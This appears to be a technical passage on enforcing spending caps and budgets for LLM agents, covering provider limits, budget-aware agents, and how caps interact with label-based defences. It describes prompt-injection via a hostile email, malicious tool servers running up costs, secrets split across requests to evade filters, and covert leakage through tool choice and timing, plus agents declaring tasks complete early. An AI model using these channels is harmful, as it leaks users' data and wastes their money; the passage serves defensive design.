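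Google Cloud enforces its spending cap using an estimate based on list prices, so it can stop requests before the actual costs are available. Those costs usually appear within a day, but sometimes later. The cap doesn't cover some spending, such as the fixed cost of storage and of servers that are already running.

A limit may not cover everything a developer expects. Anthropic's limit on a company's default workspace might not count or stop usage from its managed agents or its website, although the organization-wide limit does. Providers also change the rules. In May 2024, Willison (*OpenAI*) welcomed a new monthly cap that would reject further requests. A user later reported in *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications. A software vendor's blog post, *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*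 (Baker, 2026), dates the return of hard limits to July 2026. A developer who set a limit in 2024 and never checked it again would have been unprotected for part of that time.

Monthly limits also make poor caps for a single run, because one looping agent can spend the whole month's budget and stop every other agent in the project. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* lists an error for a limit on a single access key, so a company could limit the damage by giving each agent its own key. Baker reports that AWS and Anthropic have added limits on individual runs or sessions. For most agents, though, the harness has to enforce the cap on the run, with the provider's limit as a backup in case the harness fails.

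### What a forced stop leaves behind

Suppose Alex asks the assistant to move a meeting to a larger room. The assistant cancels the old booking, and the harness then blocks the next model call because the run has reached its cap. Alex now has no room, which is worse than either keeping the original booking or finishing the move. A cap can also stop a run after a payment has left an account but before the agent has entered it in the ledger.

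Ordering steps carefully can limit the harm if the cap stops an agent partway through a task. For example, the agent can book a new room before cancelling the old one. The harness can also reserve enough money for a group of related steps before it starts the first. For longer tasks, programmers can use a saga, a pattern from database design that pairs each step with another that reverses it. The reversing steps also cost money, so the harness has to keep part of the budget for them. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be reversed.

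A stop in the middle of a call is harder to deal with, because the harness may not know whether the action happened. *Agent libOS* records what it is about to do before each call that has outside effects, then handles an interruption according to what it can establish:

- If the call definitely never started, it releases the reservation.
- If the call finished, it charges the actual usage.
- If it can't tell, it charges the maximum when it has no better figure, and does not repeat the call automatically.

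In the last case, the system can request a receipt from the outside service if the service provides one. Otherwise, it can flag the task for a person's attention. Restoring a saved state of the agent does not undo actions the agent took outside the system.

The harness also has to identify why a request failed. Anthropic and OpenAI both return error 429 whether an account has reached its monthly spending limit or sent too many requests in a minute. Waiting and retrying is sensible if there were too many requests, but useless once the spending limit is reached, and Anthropic warns that the automatic retries in its own software will keep failing until access resumes. A harness that checks the more detailed error code can tell which limit applies, and can end the run and report the reason if it is the spending limit.

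Frameworks may leave developers to handle how a run ends when it reaches a limit. In one entry in Khan's catalogue, a user asked how to end a run gracefully at the turn limit in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and a maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

### Choosing the cap

If a spending cap is too low, it stops runs that would have succeeded, but raising it means spending more on runs that fail anyway. A common starting point is a high percentile of the cost of past successful runs. A cap at the 99th percentile would have stopped 1 in 100 of those runs.

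This rule ignores what the failed runs cost. Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 runs of the same kind of task. With a $1 cap, 800 of them would have succeeded and 150 would still have been running when they reached the cap. The table shows what higher caps would have added.

| Change in the cap | Runs that continue | Extra successes | Extra spending, at most | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
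| From $1 to $2 | 150 | 60 | $150 | $2.50 |
| From $2 to $4 | 70 | 10 | $140 | $14.00 |

If a successful run is worth $5 to the developer, a cap of $2 is better than $1 or $4, because it keeps 860 of the 870 successes and limits the loss on any one run to $2. The developer should choose a cap separately for each kind of task, and again after a change of model or price. The cap has to leave a generous margin, since Bai and colleagues found that runs of the same task could differ by a factor of 30 in token use.

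Estimating a high percentile also takes many runs. With 50 successful runs, the chance that the most expensive one reaches the true 99th percentile is only 39% (1 − 0.99^50). It takes 299 runs to raise this chance to 95%.

The records are misleading if the runs already had a cap. A run that would have succeeded at $3 looks like a failure under a cap of $2, so a developer who keeps recalculating the percentile from capped runs will set the cap lower each time. To avoid this, the developer can give a small random sample of runs a much higher cap and use only that sample to set the next cap.

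## Agents that are told their budget

A cap that only the harness tracks can stop an agent at a bad moment, such as between cancelling one room and booking another. If the model is also told its budget, it can choose cheaper steps or finish before the money runs out. But a budget in the prompt, like any other instruction there, cannot block a call that costs too much.

Anthropic offers both advisory and enforced limits. *Task budgets* describes a countdown that shows the model how many tokens it has left for a task. The documentation calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap", because the model may go over if stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes the enforced limit, a cap on the cost of one session. The platform pauses the agent when the session reaches the cap, which the developer can then raise or remove.

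The countdown includes each piece of text only once, when the model writes it or first reads it, but the provider charges for the whole history at every step, so the countdown doesn't measure the bill. In the earlier example of a run that adds 2,000 tokens per step, 50 steps would take about 100,000 tokens off the countdown, but the model would read 2.7 million in total.

### A budget that nobody enforces

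*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents keep to a budget when nothing forces them to. It used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call online services, with invented prices added. Each task had a budget of 50 and a choice of 20 tools costing 5 to 50 per call. Only tool calls counted towards the budget, and an answer earned no credit if the agent exceeded it.

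Some agents received no prices. Others received the prices and, after each call, their spending so far, but could exceed the limit. In the last two rows of the table, code refused any call that the agent could not afford. The simple search abandons lines of work that would exceed the budget, and INTENT is the paper's own method.

| | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget (%) | GPT-4.1 mini: solved (%) | GPT-5 nano: within budget (%) | GPT-5 nano: solved (%) |
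|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices | 34.5 | 19.1 | 24.7 | 18.1 |
| Prices and spending shown | 67.2 | 30.9 | 87.6 | 48.5 |
| Enforced, simple search | 100 | 44.9 | 100 | 57.2 |
| Enforced, INTENT | 100 | 63.8 | 100 | 76.0 |

Cost feedback helped a lot, but GPT-4.1 mini still overspent on about a third of the tasks, often because it kept retrying calls. Its average spending was 43.4, below the limit of 50, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the overruns. Both models are small, and stronger ones may overspend less often. But even a rare overrun can be very expensive if the agent is stuck in a loop, so the budget in the prompt can't replace the cap.

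The agents with enforced budgets solved more tasks, but they also searched or planned differently, so enforcement alone may not explain the gain.

### Pricing the rest of the plan

INTENT checks whether the agent can afford the rest of its plan as well as the next call:

1. The agent proposes a tool call and explains what it hopes to learn.
2. The harness simulates the rest of the run. A separate model, trained on records of past tool calls, writes the results, and the agent chooses its next calls. Every simulated call succeeds, so the simulation produces the list of calls that the agent intends to make.
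3. The harness estimates the probability ρ that each call will give the agent what it needs. An agent that retries until it succeeds needs 1/ρ attempts on average, so a call with price c has an expected cost of c/ρ.
4. The harness allows the proposed call if the agent can pay for it now and

   γ × Σ c/ρ ≤ remaining budget

   where the sum covers the whole plan and a larger γ makes the check more cautious.
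5. Otherwise, the harness refuses the call and shows the agent the simulated plan, so that it can look for a cheaper one.

Suppose an agent has 40 left in its budget and plans a search that costs 10 and works half the time, then a report that costs 18 and works 90% of the time. The expected cost is 10/0.5 + 18/0.9 = 40, so the plan passes with γ = 1. If the search worked only 40% of the time, the expected cost would be 45 and the harness would reject the plan, even though the two calls cost only 28 if both work on the first try.

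Errors in the estimates can't make the agent exceed the cap, because the harness separately checks that the agent can pay for the next call. INTENT used about three times as many tokens as the agent that only received cost feedback, and those tokens did not count against the budget. INTENT therefore makes most sense when tools are expensive compared with tokens.

### Stopping with budget left, or spending it all

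*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) found that web research agents often used too little of their tool budget. Each agent could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro made 14.2 searches and opened 1.4 pages. Raising both limits from 30 to 100 added only about half a search, because the agent stopped when it concluded that it had a good enough answer or was stuck.

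Budget Tracker adds a note after each tool result with the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. It also advises the model at the start on how to adapt to the remaining budget. With a limit of 100, Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, rose from 12.6% to 14.6%. With a limit of 10, the agent with the tracker scored 12.8%, about as well as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, and cost 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9.

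The tracker helped more when the cap was tight. On 500 programming tasks with a cap of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% without the tracker and 55.4% with it. With a cap of 70 calls, it solved 63.0% and 70.0%. Under the 50-call cap, both versions used about 46 calls per task, so the agent with the tracker didn't work longer. It probably submitted its solution more often before the harness cut it off. Some of the gain may come from the tracker's advice rather than the numbers it shows.

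An agent can also use up its budget deliberately. The researchers built a more elaborate system, BATS, that checks each answer and keeps starting new attempts until it runs out of calls. BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp at about $1.10 per question, eleven times the cost of the ordinary agent. That is roughly $8 for each additional correct answer, which may be worth it for some research but not for routine questions. A version that stopped at its first verified answer scored 18.7%.

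The wording of the note could matter too. Budget Tracker tells the model to "make the best use of the available resources", which suits research questions where more searching helps. For routine work, a developer could instead describe the budget as a limit and ask the model to stop once the task is done.

### Narrowing the search as the budget runs down

In Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, code decides where to spend the remaining budget. The agent explores several lines of research, which form the branches of a tree. After each step, the model scores how much progress the step made, and the system uses these scores to give each branch a value V. The system then chooses which branch to extend, with a probability proportional to

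V^(1/r)

where r is the share of tool calls or output tokens that remains, whichever is smaller. With two branches valued at 0.8 and 0.4, the better one has a 67% chance of being next when the budget is full. When a quarter is left, the exponent is 4 and the chance is 94%. If the tool calls run out or the tokens run low before any branch has produced an answer, the harness makes the model answer from the best branch.

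The limits were 5, 10 or 20 tool calls, each with a matching limit on output tokens. The baseline used the same resources to make independent attempts and took the most common answer. Across four sets of questions, GPT-OSS-20B got 33.8% exactly right using the tree with 5 calls. Using the baseline, it got 19.4% exactly right with 5 calls and 33.4% with 20.

The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time, with a limit of 10 calls. The baseline scored 26.8%, and a tree with randomly chosen branches did worse, at 21.5%. Using the values raised the score to 30.9%, and making the choice depend on the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%. But the limit did not count input tokens. Scoring each step requires extra model queries with their own input, so the saving in money could be smaller than the saving in tool calls.

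### Can an agent tell how much it still needs?

To plan within a budget, an agent must estimate what its remaining work will cost. Bai and colleagues found that models make poor estimates before they start. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the estimates improve during a run. They first let each agent work without a budget. Then, for every turn, they gave the same model the history and spending up to that point, and it had to predict a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. They applied budgets only afterwards, to determine which runs counted as failures.

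If the true remaining cost R lies within the predicted range, the prediction scores

1 − (high − low)/R

with a minimum of zero. If R lies outside the range, the score is zero. When an agent still needs 10,000 tokens, a prediction of 8,000 to 12,000 scores 0.6, while 0 to 20,000 scores nothing because it is too wide to be useful.

The study tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, web research, programming and managing a warehouse. The first three settings measured tokens, while the warehouse had limits on money, time and storage space. The models that were best at the tasks weren't always the best at estimating. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the programming tasks, but only 30.3% of its estimated ranges contained the actual token use. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, and 44.3% of its ranges were right. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, estimates that missed were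 more often too low than too high.

The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, ending each run the first time the model predicted "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't subtract the tokens used to obtain the estimates. In web research, where runs were short, the savings were close to zero.

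Training improved the yes-or-no judgement much more than the estimates of amounts. A small model's accuracy at predicting whether it would finish the puzzle rose from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training, 47% of its estimated ranges contained the true amount, up from 10.5%.

The harness can make its own forecast instead, as *TokenCast* does. On programming tasks with GPT-5.4, TokenCast's average error before the run was 144,000 tokens, only slightly better than the model's own 152,000. When the forecasts were updated after calls had finished, TokenCast's error fell to 80,000 and the model's to 126,000. In a replay of recorded runs, a budget based on TokenCast's forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed one and let the same share of runs finish.

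Agents also misjudge which calls are worth making. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked GPT-5.5 to describe people, places and other entities. It scored 0.85 without searching the web, and the same when it could choose when to search and did so for 32% of the questions. Searching for the right 39% would have raised the score to 0.94. The 0.94 is optimistic because it comes from choosing the better of two answers in hindsight, but it suggests that the model often searched for the wrong questions.

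### Training agents to keep to a budget

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models to work within budgets that change from task to task. At every turn, the model received its total and remaining budget. The researchers trained separate versions for budgets in tokens, tool calls and steps, mostly on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps.

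They measured how often the agent solved a task within its budget and how often it finished within budget when nothing cut it off. Before this training, the larger model solved only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps. It exceeded its token budget in more than half of its runs.

The table shows four of the rewards the researchers compared. R is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 otherwise. The last column is the average gap to the best method at each budget, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

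| Reward within budget | Reward over budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| R | none, because the run ends at the limit | 7.56 |
| R | 0 | 3.33 |
| R | −1 | 6.00 |
| R | R minus a penalty of up to 1 | 2.92 |

Ending training runs at the limit worked worst of these four. When the run continues but gets no reward, the model can learn from the steps it took after the limit. Agents trained with the reward of −1 generally kept to their budgets most often but solved fewer tasks. That reward scores failing within the budget above succeeding slightly over it, so the agent may become too cautious near the limit. The penalty in the last row depends on how often agents overspend at that budget and by how much.

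The trained agents also adapted to budgets they had not seen in training. With only 10 steps, three of the trained versions made about 1.9 tool calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. This is sensible, but it means a limit on steps doesn't fix the number of tool calls. No training method made the agents keep to every budget, so they still need an enforced cap.

### Setting the cap and warning the model

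Anthropic warns that if a budget looks too small for the task, the model may refuse the task, do only a small part of it or stop early. The model also finishes early if a developer's program subtracts the whole conversation history at every step, because the countdown then falls too fast. When the history is summarized, the program has to pass on the remaining budget, or the countdown starts again from the full amount.

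The software company Cognition saw its coding agent, Devin, hurry for a similar reason. According to *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), the model underestimated how much room it had left in its context window and took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished. Cognition solved this by turning on a million-token window but limiting use to 200,000 tokens. Doing the same with money would be risky, because an agent that believes it has five times its real budget will reach the cap without preparing for it.

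It is safer to show the model a budget slightly below the cap and keep the difference for finishing. Anthropic also suggests starting the visible budget at the 99th percentile of measured use, then testing higher and lower values.

The amount to reserve for closing calls depends on the length of the history. In the earlier example without a cache, three closing calls starting at step 5 would cost about $0.14 in input, while three starting at step 50 would cost about $0.95. A warning at 90% of an $8 cap would leave $0.80, which is too little for the longer run. The harness should calculate the warning point from the current cost of a call. The warning can include an instruction to complete or reverse any half-finished change and report what remains. The Budget Tracker experiments displayed the budget throughout the run, so they don't show whether a single late warning would work as well.

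The harness has to trigger this warning itself, because models detect failure late. But a model's report that it can't finish is still a good reason to pause and ask the user whether to raise the cap. Ending these runs automatically would throw away some that would have succeeded.

A larger budget doesn't always help. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a budget of 5 million tokens to build something cheap that could do a task in place of the full model. The harness ended 21 of 60 runs at the limit. When the researchers repeated those runs without the limit, some agents did much better, but most still fell short of the full model. Other agents had never reached the limit. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, often declared the task complete early.

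## How the three techniques affect one another

When a harness applies all three techniques to the same run, a refusal by one check can use up money that counts against the budget. For example, an agent that is told its budget can still waste it trying to send emails that a label policy will always block. A step that saves money can also delete information that the other checks need.

### One run through all the checks

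In outline, the combined program looks like this:

```
repeat:
    if the cap can't cover another model call: stop
    output = model(conversation, tools)
    if output is an answer: return output
    if output repeats earlier calls too often: stop
    if the cap can't cover the tool call: stop
    if output violates a label policy:
        result = refusal
    else:
        result = execute(output)
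    record the call, its result, its cost and its labels
```

The budget check appears twice because the model costs money even when no tool runs. A tool call has to pass every check, so the order of the checks has little effect on safety but does affect cost. Comparing a call with earlier ones costs almost nothing, whereas some label checks query a second model, and the harness should confirm that the budget covers that query before making it. Passing the budget check doesn't authorise a call. *Agent libOS* describes the budget as only a limit on how much otherwise acceptable work may run.

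Suppose Alex asks the agent to send Dana the summary of the Project X emails, and the search results include the hostile email. The harness keeps one label for the whole conversation. The cap is $0.40. The harness reserves $0.08 for each model call, which actually costs $0.05, and the tools are free. The loop detector stops the run when the model generates the same tool call a third time after the first two returned the same result.

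| Model call | Requested tool call | Repetition | Spent so far | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "Project X" | new | $0.05 | allow | 5 emails |
| 2 | Email Dana the summary | new | $0.10 | refuse | refusal |
| 3 | The same email | second time | $0.15 | refuse | refusal |
| 4 | The same email | third time | $0.20 | not checked | run ends |

The detector can stop this run only if the harness records refused calls along with executed ones and the model repeats the summary word for word, which is unlikely. If the model rewords the summary each time, every call looks new. The harness then refuses six emails. It stops the run before the eighth model call because the $0.35 already spent plus the $0.08 reservation exceeds the cap.

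A better detector for refusals would ignore the body of the email and count refusals that involve the same tool, recipient and policy. It could also act after a single retry, because the conversation's label can only become more restrictive, so the same policy will keep blocking the call until someone grants an exception. A failed search, by contrast, may work once the mail server recovers. In a design that labels each argument separately, such as FIDES, a new attempt with a different variable can succeed, so the detector should count only attempts with the same labels.

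### What the refusal tells the model

A model that receives only a message such as "call failed" can't distinguish a policy refusal from a network error. It would be more useful to tell the model that the conversation contains text from outside the company, that retrying won't help, and that Alex can approve the email. The model could then ask Alex in its third call, at a total cost of $0.15.

Even a clear message may not make the model stop. In the DeLoop experiments, a blocker's warnings barely changed how often the model proposed repeated calls. The cap is still necessary in case the model continues despite the message.

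The explanation also has to be safe for the planning model to read. If it quotes the subject line of a hostile email that the harness had hidden in a variable, the attacker's text reaches the model. A fixed message that names the policy and the tool avoids this.

### What a summary erases

In a longer run, the harness might summarise the history after the first refusal. If the summary leaves out the refusal, the model is likely to try again, since agents repeat calls much more often when the record is missing. The harness should therefore keep its list of past calls outside the conversation, where summarising can't remove it.

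Labels need the same protection. If the harness trusts the summary because the model wrote it, an instruction from the hostile email could return as a trusted note. The harness has to give the summary the join of the labels on everything the summarising model read. Here, that makes the summary untrusted and readable only by Alex, even if it mentions nothing from the hostile email.

Summarising can also make a label harder to relax later. Before the summary, the harness could remove the hostile email and have the model write a new message from the four internal ones. Afterwards, all five emails are mixed together in one paragraph, so the hostile one is harder to remove. The harness could summarise trusted and untrusted material separately, but that would need an extra model call.

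Another option is to shorten the history with ordinary code. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared this with keeping or deleting the history. On tasks where old tool results stayed in the history, keeping everything cost 21% more than compression at one model provider and 30% more at another. On 12 tasks that needed earlier results, agents with a compressed history succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, while agents with a deleted history succeeded on 2 with each. The experiment measured cost and success, but compression by code also helps taint tracking, because the code determines which fields to keep and can copy each field's label along with the text.

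### Paying for the label checks

Labels can add model calls as well as refusals. In the calendar example from Costa and colleagues, FIDES makes five tool calls, two of them to the quarantined model, while an ordinary agent makes two. If the planning model chooses one tool call at a time and then writes a final answer, the ordinary agent makes three model calls and FIDES makes eight. Not all calls cost the same, but a step limit based on the ordinary agent's past runs could stop FIDES before it creates the event.

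A developer who adds label checks should therefore measure costs again before setting the cap. If the remaining budget can't cover a check that uses a model, the harness should refuse the unchecked call. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the check by using up the budget first.

### How much a capped run can leak

A cap on calls also limits slow leaks through the agent's choice of tools. If each call is a free choice among k tools, a run of n calls has kⁿ possible sequences, so someone who sees the whole sequence learns at most

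n × log₂ k bits

With eight tools, each call carries at most 3 bits. A run of 100 calls can reveal up to 300 bits, and a cap of 20 calls reduces this to 60. The agent can also convey information by stopping early, but this raises the limit only to about 60.2 bits, because there are (8²¹ − 1)/7 sequences of at most 20 calls.

Sixty bits is enough to reveal some secrets. A random 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so 18 calls could reveal all of it. A 128-bit encryption key would take 43 calls, which is more than the cap allows in one run. These figures assume that each call reveals as much as possible. An outsider would normally learn less, because they observe only some of the calls and the task determines many of the choices.

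The calculation leaves out several ways to leak more:

- **Arguments:** A single web request can contain a whole password. Lan and colleagues also split secrets across several requests, which reduced their measure of leakage in a single request by 73% and got past simple filters. A confidentiality policy has to block this route, since a limit on the number of calls hardly affects it.
- **Timing:** If an observer can distinguish four different delays before each call, every call carries 2 more bits, and 20 calls can reveal 100 bits instead of 60.
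- **Repeated runs:** The count starts again with each run. Three runs of 20 calls can reveal up to 180 bits, enough for the 128-bit key if each run sends a different part.

The cap should therefore count calls by sub-agents as well, and a harness that protects a long-lived secret needs a limit across runs.

### Damage that costs almost nothing

A spending cap limits the bill, but the harm from a call may be unrelated to its price. In the mailbox example, the agent can forward a confidential message after two model calls, which would cost $0.10 at the prices above. A cap low enough to stop this would also block nearly all useful work.

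*Agents of Chaos*, a study from early 2026 in which researchers tried to disrupt agents in a live laboratory for two weeks, has two more examples. In the first, a researcher sent an agent about ten emails, each with an attachment of roughly 10 megabytes, and the email server stopped working. A token budget doesn't count storage. The second is the nine-day exchange between two agents. Its tokens would cost less than a dollar even at $15 per million, so a time limit would have ended it much sooner than any reasonable spending cap.

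### Attacks that run up the bill

Some attackers try to make the agent spend money. The software security foundation OWASP calls this "denial of wallet" in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the tenth entry in its 2025 list of the main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August, which ranks unbounded consumption sixth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

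The attacker may need no special access, because ordinary inputs such as documents or support tickets can trigger repeated calls and retries if no limit covers them (*When Agents Do Not Stop*). The experiments with injected loops that *Agents of Chaos* cites date from 2025. Newer studies examine attacks that let the agent finish its task, which gives the user less reason to suspect anything. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a malicious tool server to increase the cost of a query by up to 658 times. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) report a run that grew from 5 calls to 200 through repeated status checks and used up its step limit, but still passed the benchmark's checks. A loop detector that exempts polling could miss such a run.

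Zhang and colleagues studied a simpler source of cost, a compromised tool that returns far too much text. The harness keeps the text in the history, so the provider charges for it again at every step. The most expensive of nine normal sessions cost $0.025. Of 69 attacked sessions with a known price, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40.

A cap of $0.10 looks safer, but it interrupted nine of 24 longer tasks that involved no attack, each after the agent had reached nine of ten milestones. A second version started at $0.10 and could rise to $0.16 as the harness verified progress. With it, the agent completed 22 of the 24 tasks, compared with 13 under the fixed cap. The larger budget alone may explain the gain, since the researchers didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16 to rule this out.

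An attacker can exploit a cost cap to stop an agent by adding text or causing errors until the budget runs out and the task ends. The cap limits the financial loss, but the user still doesn't get the work done.

### Leaving money for recovery

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness designed to keep such attacks from ending the task. The harness divides a task into fixed steps, reserves tokens before each model call, and watches for repeated calls, repeated errors and a lack of progress. When it interrupts a step, it can rebuild the conversation from verified facts and try again. The money for these recovery attempts comes from a separate pool, 10% of the total budget, and each run allows at most three. The pool is never refilled, so that an attacker can't get more money by causing failures.

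They tested the design on simulated customer-service tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash. The baseline agent had the same task steps but none of these controls. The table shows the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task, baseline | Tokens per task, Bounded Autonomy | Change in tasks solved (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 0 |
| Extra text after up to four tool calls | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 |
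| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 |

The token saving was large when a single result flooded the history, but only 5.1% against false errors. Four false errors had added only 39,000 tokens to the baseline's use, so there was little to save, and the result is weak evidence of how the controls would handle a loop of hundreds of calls. Against repeated extra text, the controls saved tokens but made the agent fail more tasks.

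Recovery mattered more than these averages suggest. Across all strengths of the three attacks, the agent solved 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and 21% to 31% without it. If a harness ended the run whenever it detected a problem, an attacker could therefore stop most tasks by causing a problem.

### Limits per run, per user and per account

OWASP recommends per-user quotas, timeouts, limits on the total number of actions, and systems that keep partly working under heavy load. A cap on each run doesn't replace a per-user quota, because an attacker can trigger many runs that each stay within the cap.

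| Limit | What it contains | What it misses | Who loses service when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per run | one run that loops or grows | many small runs | the user of that run |
| Per user | many runs for one user | an attack spread over many users | that user |
| Per account | all spending with one provider | which run or user caused it | everyone on the account |

Suppose a company allows $1 per run, $10 per user per day and $1,000 per month for the whole account. An attacker emails 100 employees, and each employee's agent reads the email in ten runs that day. If the email makes every run spend its full dollar, the total is

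100 × 10 × $1 = $1,000

No run or user has exceeded a limit, but the company can't use its agents for the rest of the month. A daily limit on the account would shorten the interruption, and an alert set well below the monthly limit would give someone time to block the email.

The user quota also penalises the victims here, since the employees lose their allowance over what an outsider wrote. *Agents of Chaos* describes a similar case, in which someone who did not own the agents started the nine-day exchange, which used the owner's resources. Quotas work best against a user who abuses the service directly and can't easily create more accounts.

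Khan recommends combining limits at the provider with limits inside the program, because a provider can't divide a budget among agents in one session or cap spending across several providers. Developers can't count on tool servers to control costs either. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen projects for tool servers and their connections, and found a safeguard against runaway use in 17 and a limit on cost in only one.

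Labels could help protect the budget. The harness could allow each user only $2 a day for work in an untrusted context and keep the other $8 for trusted work. The email in the example could then use up at most $200 a day, and employees could still do tasks that didn't involve outside text. Label creep would weaken this arrangement, because an agent that reads one web page early in a long run would charge all its later work to the smaller budget.
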